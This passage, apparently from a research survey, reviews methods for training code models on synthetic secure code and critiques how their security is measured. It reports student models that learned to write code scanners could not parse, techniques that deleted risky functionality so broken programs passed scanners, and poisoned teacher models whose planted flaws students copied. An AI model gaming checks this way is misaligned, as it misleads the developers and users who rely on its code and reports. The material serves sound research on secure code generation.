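The table compares four small models before training, after SafeCoder, and after training on the 15,600 secure programs. The security figures are the share of programs in which CodeQL found no flaw, across 93 scenarios. The HumanEval figures are the share of answers that worked.

| Model | Secure: before | Secure: SafeCoder | Secure: Secure-Instruct | HumanEval: before | HumanEval: SafeCoder | HumanEval: Secure-Instruct |
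|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 47.6% | 60.6% | 69.8% | 25.5% | 32.0% | 35.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.5% | 60.4% | 66.4% | 23.0% | 31.3% | 25.9% |
| CodeGen2-7B | 48.8% | not available | 57.0% | 15.3% | not available | 16.3% |
| StarCoder-1B | 55.4% | not available | 67.5% | 11.7% | not available | 10.9% |

This plain sequence distillation, without SafeCoder's special losses, made every student's code more secure by this measure. With only 865 secure programs, CodeLlama reached 61.9%, Mistral 62.0% and StarCoder 66.2%, although CodeGen2 hardly changed.

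The untrained models, however, had never learned to follow instructions, so some of the gain in working code probably comes from learning to answer a request at all. The comparison lacks a copy trained on 15,600 ordinary programs written by the same two teachers, which would have shown how much of the security gain came from the lessons about security. The 93 scenarios also cover the same 44 types of weakness as the lessons.

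### Training on a preference between two programs

Preference training gives a model two answers to one request and teaches it to favour the better one. *ProSec* applies this to pairs of flawed and fixed code, both written by the model under training. First, Claude 3.5 Haiku combines an ordinary coding request with a description of a weakness, which produces a request that invites the mistake. The model answers it several times and a scanner picks out the flawed answers. The model then gets its own flawed program back with the scanner's finding and tries to fix it. The pipeline keeps fixes that pass the scanner. The loss for each pair is

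```
loss = − log σ( β · A(fixed) − β · A(flawed) − γ )
```

where A is the average log-probability per token that the model gives to a program, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β and γ are settings. The loss shrinks as the model comes to find the fixed program more likely than the flawed one by a margin that γ sets.

A model trained only on pairs that prefer secure code over insecure code can learn to add a security function everywhere, even to a program that only prints text to the user's own screen. *ProSec* therefore adds pairs for ordinary requests, in which the preferred answer is the ordinary program and the rejected answer is the version with the security fix.

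After this training, the share of Phi3-mini's code that the scanner flagged fell from 50.6% to 33.5%, and the share for CodeLlama-7B-Inst fell from 52.0% to 26.0%. Training the two models the same way on SafeCoder's pairs reduced the shares only to 44.7% and 40.3%, respectively. Scores on ordinary coding tasks rose slightly.

Using too few ordinary pairs made the model much worse at ordinary tasks. In a smaller test, the original model had a flaw rate of 40.8% and solved 42.8% of ordinary tasks. When the team used only a tenth of the ordinary pairs, the flaw rate dropped to 5.9%, by far the lowest in the experiment, but the model solved just 15.3% of the tasks.

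*Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (Saqib, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of about 10,000 Python requests written by GPT-4o, the teacher model, each with an insecure answer, a secure answer and an explanation. The two answers are nearly identical, so the team applied preference training only to the tokens that differ. Some student models then learned to write code that security scanners could not parse, so the scanners reported no flaws in it. Adding ordinary training on the remaining tokens countered this. The full method reduced security findings by 19% to 40% on four benchmarks.

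The same paper contains one of the few measurements of flaws in a finished synthetic corpus. Scanners found problems in 37.4% of the answers that GPT-4o had written as secure. After GPT-4o rewrote them once using the scanners' findings, 12.7% still had problems. The student models trained on this revised version improved despite the remaining flaws, but the team did not check whether the models learned those flaws.

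### Fine-tuning compared with better prompts

Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues (2026), in *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies*, compared fine-tuning on secure examples with three prompting methods. They used ten security scenarios in four programming languages and scored the results by the total severity of the weaknesses found.

| Method | Reduction in severity, average per model | Scenarios in which it introduced a new type of weakness |
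|---|---|---|
| Showing the model its own insecure code | 14% to 34% | 19% |
| A list of security instructions | 40% to 50% | 22% |
| A security prompt that the model writes for itself | 53% to 69% | 20% |
| Fine-tuning on secure code | 76% to 83% | 11% |

The figures cover the four models that received all the treatments, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The new weaknesses were often side effects of a defence. For example, a model told to check input sometimes wrote a regular expression slow enough to be a weakness itself.

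Fine-tuning probably did so well partly because the training examples were secure solutions to the same ten scenarios that the team used for testing. People wrote those examples, so the experiment shows that a model can learn security from training examples, but not that generated examples can teach it. The team also ran no functional tests.

### Programs that look secure because they do little

A model can score well on security by generating programs that do nothing, since such programs have no vulnerabilities. Most of the early work could not detect this because, as *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* (2026) points out, it measured security on one benchmark and functionality on another, so the two scores described different programs.

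Dai, Xu and Tao (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation*, measured both on the same programs, testing four techniques on two sets of more than 1,000 tasks each. SafeCoder and the earlier SVEN train on pairs of secure and insecure code. CodeGuard+ steers the model's choice of tokens, and PromSec rewrites the prompt until a scanner finds no vulnerabilities.

In many cases the techniques turned a working program into a broken one that passed the scanners. Dai and colleagues inspected such cases by hand for one model, DeepSeek-Coder. SafeCoder had deleted the risky code in 60% of its 20 cases, SVEN in 75% of its 69 and PromSec in 92% of its 63. In one example, the original program created files containing random digits, as the task required, but did not check the folder's name. With CodeGuard+, the model wrote the imports and the start of the function but left out the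 part that created the files.

PromSec made GPT-3.5's code more secure on one of the two sets, but the share of its programs that were both secure and fully working fell from 32% to 24%. SafeCoder's training did not change that share by a statistically detectable amount for Qwen2.5-Coder on either set.

The choice of scanner further inflated the apparent gains. CodeQL, which most of the original evaluations used, rated 98.8% of the programs from the SafeCoder version of Qwen2.5-Coder as secure on one set, while Bandit rated 74.8% as secure and Bearer 65.4%. Dai and colleagues checked a sample of 44 programs by hand and found that each of the three scanners had missed vulnerabilities in 12 to 19 of them.

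Li, Rabbi and colleagues had also checked by hand 291 programs that CodeQL had rated secure, and found no errors in its ratings. A likely reason for the difference is that they adapted many of their scenarios from CodeQL's own examples, which its rules are written to handle.

*Position* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) shows how a static analyzer can miss a vulnerability. A login function from a SVEN-trained model loaded a visitor's token in Python's unsafe pickle format. Bandit flagged it, but CodeQL lost track of the visitor's data inside an error-handling block and reported nothing. The paper also cites a result in which 71.9% of a SVEN model's programs were secure, but only 29.1% were both secure and working. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026), a separate audit of SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec, found that 37% to 60% of the outputs rated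 secure did not work.

These criticisms apply most directly to techniques from 2023 and 2024, such as SVEN and SafeCoder, which learned from human-written code. Dai and colleagues did not test *ProSec* or Secure-Instruct. But *ProSec*'s gains are similarly uncertain, because it measured security with a scanner and functionality on separate tasks.

### Gains that hold when both tests apply

The table shows results from tests in which a program had to both work and withstand an attack. The first six rows come from CWEval, a set of 119 tasks that Li, Rabbi and colleagues used as a second benchmark. The other two come from *AuraForge*.

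| Training | Student | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeCoder | CodeLlama-7B | CWEval | 8.9% | 7.1% |
| SafeCoder | Mistral-7B | CWEval | 12.5% | 11.5% |
| Secure-Instruct | CodeLlama-7B | CWEval | 8.9% | 22.9% |
| Secure-Instruct | Mistral-7B | CWEval | 12.5% | 18.3% |
| Secure-Instruct | CodeGen2-7B | CWEval | 7.4% | 7.5% |
| Secure-Instruct | StarCoder-1B | CWEval | 6.1% | 7.4% |
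| *AuraForge* | Qwen3.5-4B | SusVibes, 186 Python tasks | 2.1% | 5.9% |
| *AuraForge* | Qwen3.5-4B | 82 JavaScript and TypeScript tasks | 0.0% | 8.5% |

SafeCoder's gain disappears. Secure-Instruct's gain is clear for CodeLlama, smaller for Mistral (about seven tasks), and close to zero for the other two models. The published summary gives an average improvement of 56.6% over the original models, but this is a relative figure largely determined by CodeLlama's result.

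The *AuraForge* student, trained on runs that had passed security tests, also improved on the JavaScript and TypeScript tasks. Its working solutions there rose from 10 to 30, and 7 of the 30 were also secure. Across both sets of tasks, its secure solutions rose from 4 of 34 working ones (12%) to 18 of 82 (22%). The rise in the number of secure solutions is too large to be luck, but the rise in their share of working code could still be chance.

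The team trained another copy on runs selected with human-written security tests. Of its 68 working solutions, 14 (21%) were secure, so the choice of security tests made little difference to that share. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is far more capable, reached only 19.7% on the JavaScript and TypeScript tasks.

### Why success here says little about strength

Secure-Instruct's results on CodeLlama and Mistral are fairly good evidence that training on generated code can change how secure a model's own code is, so insecure generated code could make it less secure. But the experiments that teach security differ from training on an ordinary corpus in several ways, and most of these differences strengthen the effect.

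The largest difference is the density of security-related examples. All 15,600 programs in Secure-Instruct's main set are about security, while *ProSec* found that only about 0.7% of the requests in an ordinary instruction set led a model to write flagged code. This figure is also a rough estimate of F, the flawed share of a corpus, for an unfiltered corpus written by such a model. At that rate, a corpus of five million programs would contain about 35,000 flawed ones, more than twice the number of programs in Secure-Instruct's set. But the flaws would be spread over many types of weakness and surrounded by safe answers to similar requests.

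SafeCoder, *ProSec* and the method of Saqib and colleagues also show the student which version is wrong by using the flawed one as a negative example. An ordinary corpus doesn't mark the pasted query as a mistake or the safe query as correct, so a flaw would have to spread by repetition alone.

The student's starting point matters too. CodeLlama wrote flawed code in about half of its answers before any training, so secure examples could correct a lot. Examples with the same common mistakes would have changed less. This fits the result from Improta and colleagues, whose unfiltered training data barely changed the number of security findings. For common weaknesses, flawed training data may mainly keep the student from improving.

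A student model can, however, learn a flaw that is new to it. In Chaudhari and colleagues' experiments, students of poisoned teachers usually wrote the planted flaws, while a clean teacher's student never did. Yet the *AuraForge* student trained only on secure solutions, and about four fifths of its working programs were still insecure. A planted flaw is a single pattern to copy, but secure programming requires many separate defences, and 594 training runs can include only a few examples of each. A specific bad habit may therefore pass to a student more easily than good security in general.

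### Choices for someone building a corpus

The cheapest improvement is probably to ask the teacher for more security-sensitive code. If fewer than one request in a hundred gives the teacher a chance to make a security mistake, the student will see few examples of avoiding one. *ProSec* spent about $5 per type of weakness generating such requests. It had a model write 10,000 for each type and kept the 2,000 most varied, because the raw output was repetitive. Coverage can vary widely between types, so each one needs checking. SafeCoder's search of real commits found 71 examples of cross-site scripting but only one of a weakness in file permissions (CWE-732).

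A builder can also ask the teacher for secure answers to ordinary requests. *SecPI* (2026) had DeepSeek-R1 solve tasks from a large general coding dataset under a prompt about security, then used its written reasoning as training data. This approach needs no special security corpus. But asking alone is not enough, since more than a third of GPT-4o's supposedly secure answers had findings.

When a scanner or test finds a flaw, rewriting the program is usually better than dropping it and losing an example of the task. *Lightweight Yet Secure* (2026) describes a pipeline that repaired scripts from The Stack. In manual checks, 96% to 98% of the scripts kept their original function. The pipeline also kept scripts that were already secure, so that the student model would learn not to change secure code.

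One round of rewriting appears to be the right amount. When Saqib and colleagues ran three rounds instead of one, the share of answers with findings fell only from 12.7% to 9.4%, and the code became so over-engineered that students trained on it wrote worse programs. Each rewritten program should pass its functional tests again, or the corpus may fill up with functions from which the teacher has deleted the risky part. Tessa and colleagues warn in *Position* that adding model-written "secure" examples to scarce security data risks the kind of drift seen in repeated training. Keeping a good share of ordinary code prevents some of the damage, as *ProSec*'s collapse to 15.3% shows.

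Researchers should evaluate the trained student model with a test they did not use to build the corpus, since the same scanner would miss the same flaws again. The score should also depend on whether the code works. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) lowers the score of secure programs that do not work.

To find out what the teacher contributed, the builder needs to train a second student without the teacher, as Sumit and colleagues did. Human answers are ideal but scarce. Repaired versions of the teacher's answers are easier to get, and comparing the original student with one trained on them would show the effect of the flaws alone. Comparing the two students requires more tasks than the 119 in CWEval, where a difference of two or three would not be meaningful.
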